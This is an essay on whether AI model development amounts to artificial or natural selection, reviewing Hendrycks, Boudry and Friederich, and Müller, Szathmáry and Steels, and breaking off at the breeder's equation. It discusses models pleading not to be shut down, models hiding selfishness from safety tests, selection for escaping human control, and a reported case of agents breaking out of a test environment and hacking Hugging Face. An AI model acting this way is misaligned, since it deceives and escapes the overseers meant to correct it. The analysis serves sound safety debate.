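# How strong selection is when developers control the copying of AI systems

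## How AI models are copied and what counts as selection

In biology, selection is a change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. When people decide which variants leave copies, as farmers do with sheep, biologists call it artificial selection. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems make decisions that look similar. They produce many versions of a system, keep a few, put one or two on sale and build the next from what they kept. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, trace this comparison to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 predicted that people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. How far the comparison holds for present-day AI depends on what gets copied and who decides.

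### The life of a model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of its weights. These are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine what text the model produces in response to its input. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can copy the model exactly and run it.

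Research leads at the developer choose a model's design and training data, and executives approve the computing bill. The weights start as random numbers or as the weights of an older model. A training program then feeds the model text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating this for weeks or months. People sometimes call this evolution, which is confusing because the program is adjusting a single model at this stage, and nobody is selecting the best from a population of rivals.

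The program periodically saves the weights as a checkpoint. Staff train a promising checkpoint further in several ways, on examples of good answers or on ratings of its own answers, to produce a handful of candidates. They test the candidates, keep some and drop the others. This is the first stage at which there are variants to choose between, and researchers choose based largely on test scores.

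Senior managers decide whether to release a model, usually after receiving reports from safety testers and commercial staff. The released model then runs on servers, and each running copy is called an instance. The developer decides how much hardware to give the model, though customer demand strongly influences the amount. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download (open weights), but it then no longer controls the number of copies.

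When a developer builds a successor, research leads decide what it takes from the old model. They may continue training the old weights, train a new model on the old one's outputs (distillation), or start again from random weights and reuse only code and data. A lineage is a series of models in which each is built from an earlier one or trained on its output. At some point the developer withdraws the old model and shuts down its instances, typically because a newer one is better or cheaper to run. The old model's files can stay in storage after withdrawal, so somebody can load them again.

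Boudry and Friederich describe all of this as reproduction under full human control. Their example is GPT-4, which did not bring about its own successor by competing in the wild. Their account is a sketch by philosophers and doesn't document how any particular company makes these decisions, but it seems right for the period they describe.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual statement of what selection requires comes from a geneticist, Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. He reduced Charles Darwin's theory to three principles:

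1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations (heredity).

While all three hold, the population will change. Lewontin stressed that they don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so culture would serve as well as genes. They also don't specify why some variants reproduce faster, and they don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still evolve if one divides faster. He also described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which RNA molecules evolved without cells. With an inhibitor present, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original type took 4.1. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. The experimenters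 chose what went into the tube, but nobody picked out the faster molecules.

Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. A breeder who kills aggressive dogs produces differences in reproduction just as a hard winter does. Boudry and Friederich point out that the conditions still hold when intelligent people set every criterion of selection. So even if AI models meet them, we can infer almost nothing from that about which traits will spread.

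Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems easily meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection. Variation and unequal copying are easy to establish, but heredity is harder. Hendrycks counts it as present even when a developer trains a model from scratch, because the developer reuses successful designs, datasets and training environments. But *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007), a philosopher's comparison of several versions of the conditions, includes a stricter one by John Endler, which requires a resemblance between parent and offspring that is at least partly independent of a common environment. Two models that behave alike because the same team gave them the same data are like two unrelated plants from one greenhouse. One could reply that the data and code are the hereditary material and the weights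 are the body that grows from them. That view is coherent, but it implies that the data and code are what evolves, and that a trait that arose in one model's weights would not be passed on. The difficulty goes away when a successor starts from the old model's weights or learns from its outputs.

Two of Godfrey-Smith's problem cases also apply to AI models. In one, some individuals die off faster than others and none reproduce. He leans towards saying that such culling is part of evolution by natural selection but not enough by itself. Keeping one checkpoint out of ten and deleting the rest is culling in this sense, and it has lasting effects only if new variants then come from the survivor. In the other case, every individual leaves two offspring, but one type does so in half the time. If the fast type doubles every day and the slow type every two days, after ten days one founder of the fast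 type has 1,024 descendants and one founder of the slow type has 32. Similarly, a model that outsiders can adapt in a day may leave more descendants than an equally popular one that takes them a month.

An account of selection must also specify what the individuals are. Lewontin argued more broadly that selection can act on molecules, cells, organisms and populations at once, sometimes in opposite directions. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle called red crowds out the normal particle inside a cell, but a mould that carries only the mutant dies. Similarly, an AI model might run in a million instances but leave no successor because the developer built the next model from a different checkpoint.

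The word "generation", meaning one round of making variants and choosing which to carry forward, is useful only when the unit is specified, such as checkpoints or models. Developers can go through several generations of checkpoints while producing one generation of models. Instances start and stop constantly, but all instances of one model share the same weights, so this turnover does not make the weights evolve.

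### Choosing with and without a purpose

Natural selection in the narrower sense has no chooser, and most people who worry about evolving machines have this sense in mind. Godfrey-Smith sees no need to distinguish natural from artificial selection within biology, partly because preference and choice play a causal role in many cases that everyone calls natural. But the distinction matters a good deal for predicting outcomes, because if you know what a chooser wants, you can say something about what will spread. For example, many dog breeds are meek because people wanted meek dogs.

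Breeders can change a breed without intending to. In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a new strain with a particular goal in mind, from unconscious selection. A man who keeps pointers, for example, tries to get good dogs and breeds from his best ones with no wish to alter the breed, but over centuries this practice alters it. Darwin also described two flocks of Leicester sheep, whose owners, Buckley and Burgess, had both bred purely from the stock of the breeder Bakewell for more than fifty years. The flocks ended up looking like different varieties, which neither man could have expected. In the chapter *Selection by Man* of a later book, Darwin added that unconscious selection shades into methodical selection and that only the extreme cases are clearly distinct.

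AI development involves both methodical and unconscious selection. A team that picks checkpoints because they refuse to help with weapons is selecting methodically. When customers choose the assistant they like best and a company builds its next model on whichever one sold, the process is closer to the unconscious selection practiced by the pointer-keepers. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, argue that Darwin's categories form a continuum from deliberate breeding to nature. They say unconscious selection preserves the traits people care about and, indirectly, others that may be of no use to them. Developers who control which models are copied therefore don't necessarily control which traits result.

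### Domestication as control over reproduction

*Self domestication and the evolution of language* quotes a common definition from the zoologist Juliet Clutton-Brock, in which a domestic animal is one bred in captivity for subsistence or profit by a community that controls its breeding, territory and food. Boudry and Friederich use control of breeding as their test and apply it to AI. A population is domesticated while people decide which of its members reproduce, and feral once it reproduces without them. House cats are incompletely domesticated by this test because the great majority choose their own mates.

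The test for domestication does not cover temperament. People have bred some dogs to fight, and those dogs are still domesticated. If an army develops AI systems for attack and keeps the most lethal version each time, those systems are also fully domesticated, even though they are extremely dangerous.

Biologists disagree about how to define domestication. Purugganan (2022) argues in *What is domestication?* that most definitions focus on human intention and so play down unconscious selection. He prefers to define it as one species controlling another's fitness in return for resources or services, so insects can also be domesticators. Lord, Larson and colleagues reject human control as the test in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*. They consider a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside a niche that humans have made. Brookshire (2025) reported for *National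 Geographic* that populations of dogs and bedbugs meet this definition, while horses and pigs do not.

The niche definition of domestication would be unhelpful for AI models. A model that had copied itself onto rented servers would still count as domestic because it needed chips and electricity from people, even though its developer had lost control of it. Control over reproduction is the better test because that control might change.

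### How a trait spreads when nobody chose it

Developers cannot separate a model's weights into useful and harmful parts, so when they copy a model for one trait, they copy all its other traits too. Traits they did not choose can become common in several ways, which call for different remedies.

Hitchhiking happens when a trait spreads because it is linked to another trait that is being selected. *The type of bottleneck matters*, a study of small managed populations, defines genetic hitchhiking as a change in a variant's frequency because it is inherited along with another variant under positive selection. According to *Deleterious alleles in the context of domestication, inbreeding, and selection*, even harmful variants should become more common as long as their combined harm is smaller than the advantage of the favoured variant beside them. Darwin called a related pattern correlation of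 growth (hairless dogs, for example, have imperfect teeth) and warned that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts unintentionally. A language model's habit of flattering users might spread because the training that made the model helpful also produced that habit.

A trait can also spread because it looks like the one the developer wants. Darwin remarked that people can hardly select for anything but externally visible traits, and a developer's tests have the same limit. Hendrycks notes that appearing useful can be enough to get a product adopted. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a safety test would pass that test as easily as a safe model. The developer then doesn't get the trait it wanted, whereas with hitchhiking it gets that trait and something extra. Choosing more strictly by the same test would make the problem worse.

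Traits can also become more common by chance, which biologists call drift. If four companies build all the leading models and one goes bankrupt over a bad property deal, the habits of the other three companies' models become more common for reasons unrelated to those habits. Drift is strongest when there are few lineages, and having few lineages also weakens deliberate choice. Darwin observed that when animals are scarce, their owners let all of them breed, whatever their quality. He cited a writer named Marshall, who said that the sheep in parts of Yorkshire could never improve because poor people kept them in small lots.

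A trait that makes a model harder to retire matters more than a harmless one like floppy ears. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems that plead not to be turned off are more likely to win protection from some people, whether or not the systems are conscious. Suppose users protest when a developer withdraws such a model, so the developer keeps it running and, because it is popular, trains the next model on its outputs. The pleading has then increased the number of copies and passed to a successor, although nobody wanted that result and the model may not have wanted anything.

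The chain is easy to break. A model that stays in service longer runs as more instances, but it has no descendants unless the developer uses its weights or outputs for something new. A developer who notices the pleading can also drop that candidate before release. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, which would put those systems at a reproductive disadvantage. This control over copying is the main reason anyone has offered for thinking that resistance to deletion will not spread. It can prevent the spread only if developers can see the trait, and only while they decide what gets copied.

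## The argument over whether AI systems are bred or compete

All sides accept that developers currently choose which models to copy, but disagree about how much that choice can achieve. If companies have to pick whatever beats their rivals, their preference for tame systems may have little effect. But if they keep some freedom to choose, they resemble breeders, who have made many animals much tamer than their wild ancestors.

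### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, such as running an advertising campaign.) Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has had the same worry. Boudry and Friederich quote him as saying that unless people program advanced systems correctly, selection will favour systems that put their own survival first.

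Hendrycks supports the claim about selection with a story that he labels speculative. Companies at first check an AI's work carefully. After months without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. They then give the AI larger and vaguer tasks, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. People make every decision in the story, but competition limits their choices, because a company that refuses to hand over this much loses to one that agrees.

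Hendrycks's main example of how selfish traits win compares the limits that two companies put on their agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and some illegal things besides, so its most profitable plan is at least as profitable as the first agent's. Hendrycks expects the less scrupulous agents to outperform the others and spread.

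The inequality is correct, but it shows less than Hendrycks needs. It assumes that the agent picks the plan that is best for the company, with fines, lawsuits and lost customers counted in the profit. An agent that breaks the law to enrich its owner is ruthless on its owner's behalf. Hendrycks applies "selfish" to agents with no motivation to cooperate with humans, while Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for a system whose unconditional goals include its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, whatever its designers want. A criminal company could breed ruthless agents for years and still be able to switch them all off.

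Hendrycks tries to close this gap by adding that an agent can achieve its goals only while it keeps running, so many agents will come to protect themselves. But once a company wants to shut an agent down, the agent's resistance is a nuisance and gives the company a reason not to buy another. His argument works better for agents that make themselves hard to replace, for example by becoming part of a power grid or a financial system, because the owner then has much to lose by switching.

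He also argues that a few careful developers would not solve the problem, because even if they build altruistic agents, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. Because this claim is about the whole population of AI systems, a critic cannot answer it by pointing to one well-run laboratory.

According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses an appendix to set aside the question of whether it matters that people are doing the choosing, on the ground that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. His account of competition contains a better reason for setting it aside. If a developer that prefers a gentler but less profitable system goes bankrupt, its preference has no effect on which systems exist ten years later. The market has selected among developers, and the survivors choose what the market rewards. On this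 view, a developer has about as much freedom as a farmer who must grow what the supermarket will buy.

Hendrycks expects the process to speed up greatly once AI systems develop other AI systems. He imagines hundreds or thousands of modifications an hour, and millions or billions of generations within a human lifetime. These figures apply to a late stage of his scenario, when people no longer approve each round, and can't be used to estimate how fast companies now replace their models.

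### Darwinian spaces and the two meanings of selection

Friederich is much more worried about AI risk than Boudry, and the two had been trying to persuade each other for years when they wrote their answer. Their paper covers only the argument from selection and leaves out instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself and gather resources.

Their framework comes from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space", which has a dimension for each feature that can make evolution more or less typical. One dimension is how faithfully parents pass on their traits. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning whether small changes tend to have small effects on success. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own character rather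 than luck. Wild animals are close to the corner of the space where evolution is most typical. Slime moulds are further away because they have no clear division between reproductive cells and other cells. Most computer viruses are also marginal cases, since they copy themselves but produce no new heritable variants.

Boudry and Friederich place AI development far from the typical corner. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas wild evolution mostly proceeds by small changes. Companies also borrow ideas from competitors, which tangles the lines of descent, while wild animals inherit from only one or two parents. It is also unclear where new variants will come from. In DNA, they come from copying errors, which occur about once per 100,000 letters before the cell's repair machinery removes most of them. Computers copy files too accurately for errors to matter much, so designers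 may have to introduce variation deliberately. Designers also have foresight, which they use to guide both the making of variants and the choice among them. Boudry and Friederich consider the guided choice more important.

A population far from the typical corner can still be dangerous, as borrowing between lineages shows. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection is less effective when lineages are tangled, but bacteria often borrow genes from unrelated bacteria, and this is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, which reports on a later paper by other researchers, applies the same comparison to AI systems that could find and incorporate code written elsewhere. Such borrowing makes it harder to tell which lineage is winning, but it can also spread a harmful trait to more of the population. Godfrey-Smith's dimensions measure how well a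 standard Darwinian account fits a population, not how fast it changes or how dangerous it is.

Boudry and Friederich's central criticism is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In the broad sense it covers any case in which Lewontin's three conditions hold, including a kennel. In the narrow sense it covers only blind selection, with nobody choosing. With the senses marked, his argument runs as follows:

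1. AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions, so AI systems undergo natural selection (broad sense).
2. Natural selection (narrow sense) tends to produce selfish creatures.
3. AI systems will therefore tend to become selfish.

The conclusion does not follow, because the evidence for the second step comes from wild animals. Dogs are a counterexample, since a dog that is aggressive towards people leaves fewer descendants when its owner kills it or stops it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich warn, though, that domestication does not guarantee safety.

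I think this criticism is right about the general argument, which rests entirely on biology. It doesn't apply to the argument from competition, which Hendrycks can restate without mentioning wild animals, by saying that companies will select selfish agents because selfish agents make money. Boudry and Friederich recognise this and grant that rivalry between companies can produce a result that no company wanted. But they cite nuclear power and aviation, two other risky technologies, to argue that even ruthless market competition need not produce the dispositions that blind selection produces. The remaining disagreement is about what customers, regulators and managers reward, and biology is of little help in settling it.

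They agree with Hendrycks about feral systems. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, and new variants arose among the copies, blind selection could take over, which they accept would be gravely dangerous. But they add a case that the comparison with animals tends to hide. An intelligent system that escaped human control might plan its successors according to its own criteria, which a feral animal cannot do. Such a system would not be domesticated, but the selection would not be blind either.

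### Whether the deception objection is circular

An intelligent system might work out what its developers are selecting for. If it was already a little selfish, it could hide this during testing and so survive a process meant to remove it. Boudry and Friederich raise this objection to their own view and give two answers. The first is that the objection threatens to be circular, since a system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide its selfishness. The second is that for the process to be genuinely Darwinian, deception would have to continue over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever managing to respond. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

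The charge of circularity is fair if the deception objection is meant to explain where selfishness comes from, but not if the objection is about whether breeders can remove it. Selection never explains where the first variant of anything comes from. An antibiotic, for example, kills susceptible bacteria but does not create the first resistant one. The deception objection likewise needs only one selfish system that arose in some other way, such as through an accident of training or the instrumental reasoning that Boudry and Friederich left out of their paper.

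Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate checkpoints, of which 100 are openly selfish, 10 are selfish but hide it, and 890 are harmless. A test catches 95 of the openly selfish ones and passes everything else. Of the 905 candidates left, 15 are selfish, so the selfish share has fallen from 11 percent to under 2 percent. The test has worked well, but 10 of the 15 remaining selfish candidates hide their selfishness, compared with 10 of 110 before the test.

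However often the developer repeats the test, the share of hidden selfish candidates will never rise much above 1 percent, because the harmless ones pass too. Concealment gives a selfish candidate an advantage only over openly selfish rivals. To become common, the hidden type would also need to score better at something the developer wants, or be lucky when the developer picks a single winner. Boudry and Friederich are therefore right that deception alone does not produce a steady build-up of selfishness. They are wrong to suggest that this answers the objection, because a developer that releases only one model could pick a hidden selfish one by chance.

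They reply to that last point by leaving out any catastrophe caused by one deceptive system with no gradual build-up, because it would not be Darwinian. They concede that this distinction would be small consolation to the victims. The exclusion is reasonable for a paper on natural selection, but it means their argument offers no general assurance about deceptive systems.

### Breeder scenarios and ecosystem scenarios

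In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their definition, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is close to the difference between domesticated and feral systems. They don't claim that today's models are already evolving in the wild.

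The three authors do think developers are moving in that direction. Developers already use repeated rounds of variation and selection to improve prompts and whole models. The three single out the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, and contrast such methods with Tierra, a computer environment in which small programs copied themselves without anyone setting a goal. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still chose the tests the Darwin Gödel Machine's offspring had to succeed on. He published a version of this essay in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

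The paper also warns against imperfect control over reproduction, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Such control selects most strongly for traits that help systems escape it, much as pesticides select for resistant pests. The paper therefore calls for human control over the copying of AI systems to be central, absolute and complete. The warning applies only once something is reproducing in spite of the controls, because a stored model that is never copied doesn't evolve resistance.

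Boudry quotes several of their objections to the comparison with domestic animals, including that it assumes central control. With open weights, and with templates that let anyone set up an agent, copying and modifying take little effort, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. The three authors think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that it is still breeding when there are many breeders. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dogs with no central programme, often without meaning to change them. He adds that a variety of breeders pulls a population in different directions, which should make it less likely that all AI systems end up selfish and dominant.

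Boudry's historical point is sound, but his conclusion has two problems. First, variety protects a population only against traits that some breeders like and others dislike. If nearly every user wants a system that is cheap, persuasive and willing to act without asking, thousands of independent users will all select for those traits. Second, culling requires control of every copy. A company with sole custody of a model can delete a bad candidate, but once ten thousand people hold copies, all of them would have to delete theirs. Even if each of them is a careful breeder, the trait can still survive in the hands of the least careful. Boudry can therefore still call the process breeding, but it may lack the control over which traits survive that made breeding reassuring.

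The next objection is that selection happens at several stages of a system's life. A developer may select for docility, but a platform that uses the model may select for engagement or for getting past content filters, and an attacker may select for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry agrees that this happens and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He says that the harm comes from people with bad purposes, so calling the resulting systems "selfish" adds nothing, and that we could equally say poodle genes manipulate us into finding poodles cute.

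He is right about the word, but it is more useful to ask whether these later choices affect what anyone builds next. A platform breeds for flattery if it trains its own model on the conversations that kept people talking longest, but not if it only switches its customers to the most flattering of five available models. Attackers who save the versions that get past filters are an awkward case for Boudry. They are breeders, but they breed for the ability to defeat other people's controls. Their systems would be domesticated in relation to the attackers and close to a pest for everyone else.

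### Selecting for intelligence

The strongest objection concerns the traits being selected. The paper argues that farmers selected animals for traits like milk, colour and size, which did not affect anyone's ability to control the animals. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what lets people control animals. A figure in the paper, reproduced by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, shows that control stays constant as the animals change but may erode as AI systems score higher on benchmarks.

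Boudry answers with the example of chess programs, which engineers have selected for playing strength for decades. The programs now play far better than any grandmaster, and they are no harder to control than before. He argues that a desire to survive or dominate does not develop automatically as ability grows. Somebody has to program it directly, or it has to arise from thousands of generations of blind selection.

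Chess programs refute the claim that greater ability always means less control, but they are an unusually easy case because they can only play chess. A chess program can't write to its owner, rent a server or find a flaw in an operating system, so its skill doesn't affect whether anyone can switch it off. Developers now select general models for skill at programming, planning and persuasion, which a system would need to get around its operators.

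The two sides are also talking about different things. The paper's argument concerns the ability to escape control, while Boudry mostly discusses the desire to. Neither is much of a problem without the other, just as a dog that can open a latch is not much of a problem if it likes the house. If you accept Boudry's view of desire, growing ability is less alarming, but it still removes a safeguard, because people have to rely more on the system having no reason to misbehave.

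A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* raised a case that tests both positions. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter thought intense competence at the task was enough to explain this, without any malice. The case counts against Boudry's use of chess programs, since general ability did weaken control even though no one had bred the models for dominance. But it doesn't show evolution, because an agent that breaks out leaves no descendants unless it is copied, by itself or by somebody else, with changes that later copies inherit.

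### What selection acts on

Boudry also draws support from Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote independently about AI and evolution. Boudry quotes him as saying that selection in machine learning operates on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems under pressure to survive. Drexler also notes that many current products are loose collections of models. One product might use dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity in charge.

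The argument is that evolution gave animals a drive to survive because whole animals live or die. If a gazelle is careless about lions and gets killed, its useful traits, such as good digestion, are lost with it. But when a researcher finds that a new training method raises scores and applies it to the next ten models, the method spreads without any model needing a drive to survive. If a company keeps a product's search component and replaces the component that writes the answers, it is hard to say what has survived, and harder to say what would have had such a drive.

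This is a strong reason to doubt that ordinary development breeds a survival instinct, but a weaker reason to doubt that selection shapes behaviour. Developers judge a system's parameters, or weights, by the behaviour they produce, just as breeders judge genes they cannot see by looking at the animal. If developers keep the weights that please their testers, they can spread a habit of pleasing testers without any system facing death.

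Boudry uses Drexler's point to argue that "deception" by a language model is only an appearance. A moth with false eyes on its wings understands nothing, but the deception affects how many copies its genes leave. He says that a deployed language model is different because its future copying doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is roughly true of deployed models that leave no descendants, but not of a checkpoint under test, which the developer may keep or discard depending on how it behaves. Boudry also says that models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing, in which people deceive one another. That may well be true, but selection can still preserve a tendency that began as imitation. This happens if the weights that produce misleading answers get better ratings and become the basis of the next model.

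Drexler's account may also fit less well as developers build agents that keep their own notes. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite an agent that revises its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. If customers copy successful agents, along with their memory and tools, they are selecting something much more like a whole system.

### The exchange in PNAS

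Boudry sent PNAS a shorter version of his answer as a letter, in which he said the authors overstated how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July, in *Reply to Boudry*, that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can evaluate increasingly complex systems only by their outward behaviour. They call this evaluation "phenotypic", after the biological term for an organism's observable traits. It limits how well anyone can test for rare, catastrophic failures.

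In the simplest case, a model fails with probability *p* on each occasion, independently, and testers see no failures in *n* trials. The probability of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 10,000 clean trials, testers can be reasonably confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the public then uses the model ten million times a day, up to 3,000 failures a day would be consistent with the test. There could be even more in practice, because users do things that testers didn't think of, and a model might behave differently when it detects a test.

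Boudry concedes that evaluation will be mostly phenotypic and that this carries some risk, but he points out that all breeding was phenotypic until recently. People bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics, and the results were good enough. The comparison settles very little, because it leaves out the large differences in scale. A developer that misjudges a model may have a million instances with the same flaw before anyone notices, whereas a breeder's misjudgement produces one bad dog and is soon noticed. However, developers can do things that medieval breeders could not, such as withdrawing every copy they hold at once.

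Müller and colleagues add that usefulness and controllability trade off against each other, which makes the risk worse. An agent that asks permission before every step is easy to supervise but tedious to use. This is a milder and more plausible version of Hendrycks's claim about competition, because it requires only that customers dislike being interrupted, not that they want selfish agents. They give no data on the size of the trade-off. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart for the opposite tendency, that companies compete to build better-aligned models and newer models score better on alignment tests. I put limited weight on those scores, because they would rise whether models were becoming more trustworthy or developers were selecting models that do well on the tests.

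### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of the dispute is about words. Boudry and Friederich themselves say this of whether breeding counts as natural selection, and it is also true of whether an addictive chatbot is "selfish". People who agreed on every fact about AI development could still answer both questions differently. The same is largely true of whether ten thousand users of an open model are breeders or an ecosystem.

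The argument over precaution is about values as well as facts. Müller and colleagues say that when the possible harms include the collapse of society, governments should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that this principle ignores what people lose by going without a technology, citing the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on the policy closest to this subject.

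Rana and Singh offer a way to make the rest of the dispute more factual. They say the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation without measurable thresholds, and they propose checking a system for five things:

- whether it can create copies or new instances of itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning itself;
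- what rewards certain versions over others, for example benchmarks, engagement or avoiding detection;
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of lineage, including prompts, memory and merged models. This is a considerable improvement on asking whether AI is domesticated, because an auditor could check each item. But the thresholds they propose are bans and required safeguards, such as a ban on systems that acquire cloud computing by themselves and mandatory shutdown tests specified in advance. They do not say how much variation or how strong a reward would be dangerous.

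Boudry and his critics also disagree about what would happen after an escape. Boudry thinks feral AI systems will probably appear at some point, by accident or through malice, and will be very hard to stamp out. He expects a long arms race that neither side finally wins, as with computer viruses, which have caused decades of trouble without a true catastrophe. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because under his own earlier classification with Friederich, most computer viruses produce no heritable variation. Defenders have mainly been fighting copies of things that people wrote, and we have little experience of malicious software that evolves. A reader of his essay supported his view better by pointing out that feral dogs still wag their tails. A feral AI would likewise start with whatever traits its developers had bred into it, and it might take a long time to lose them.

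How long this would take depends on the number of generations, which none of these authors works out. Müller and colleagues asked in their paper on evolvable AI whether we were approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of wild selection behind it, while AI systems have had none. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant the comparison as a point about regulation. They also expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms, partly because AI systems could pass on what they learn and improve themselves by design. Boudry says in one essay that a drive to dominate would take thousands of generations of blind selection, and in the other he refers to millions of rounds. He derives neither figure, and they differ enough to change the conclusion.

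## Calculations of what few generations and few lineages allow

In an appendix, Hendrycks says that anyone who thinks selection among AI systems is too weak to matter must show either that natural selection will not happen at all or that its intensity will be low. Showing low intensity, he says, means arguing for slow adaptation, few different agents and little competition. Release lists and a few formulas from animal breeding are enough for a rough check of whether the intensity is low.

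Little competition is the hardest of these to defend. CNA reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*, that OpenAI, Google and Meta were releasing models rapidly to attract developers and business customers. Anthropic had just priced its new Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million of output, less than it charged for earlier Fable models. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

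But critics need to show less than Hendrycks asks of them, because the rate of change under selection is a product of several factors, and a single factor close to zero makes the whole effect negligible. If models inherit nothing from their predecessors, even intense competition between companies will not change the models' traits over generations.

### How many generations there have been

OpenAI's *Changelog* gives dates for the company's releases, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* covers Claude models from the first version on. The table counts each numbered release in three product lines as one generation and leaves out cheaper side models such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

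| Line | Releases counted | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leading GPT models | 9 (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol, 6 Astra, 6.2 Astra) | August 2025 to November 2026 | 2 months |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet | 9 (3, 3.5, a revised 3.5, 3.7, 4, 4.5, 4.6, 5, 5.5) | early 2024 to September 2026 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus | 9 (3, 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5) | early 2024 to September 2026 | 4 months |

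Some of the recent Claude names come from a third-party list, *Anthropic models*. The final dates for Sonnet and Opus assume that Anthropic sets a model's earliest retirement date one year after release, as it did for Sonnet 5. Even counting earlier models, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has released many more than fifteen generations. OpenAI had about five leading models between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5, and Anthropic had six general models before Claude 3.

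The count could be too low. OpenAI changes the model behind ChatGPT without giving it a new number, and its changelog lists five such snapshots between May and October 2026. Staff also choose among checkpoints several times before a release, and companies rarely publish how often.

It could also be too high, because a predecessor in a product line need not be the next model's parent. Anthropic calls Sonnet 4.6 the predecessor of Sonnet 5 in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), but that would be true even if the two shared no weights. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained those models with methods similar to Astra's, so they are related to Astra at least in that way. In a few cases the descent is clear. For example, OpenAI describes GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini as a distilled model. Two names can also belong to one model. Anthropic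 explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) that these are the same model with different safeguards, so they would count once.

The number of frontier developers is an equally rough estimate. CNA names four companies, including Anthropic, and a looser definition of the frontier would add a few more. The calculations below use five lineages and ten generations, round numbers of about the right size.

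### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the result of one round of selection with a short formula:

*R* = *h*²*S*

The selection differential, *S*, is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the average of all the candidates. The response, *R*, is how far the next generation's average lies above the previous generation's. The heritability, *h*², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that their offspring keep, on average. The change across generations is therefore proportional to the change that selection makes within a generation, as LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* states.

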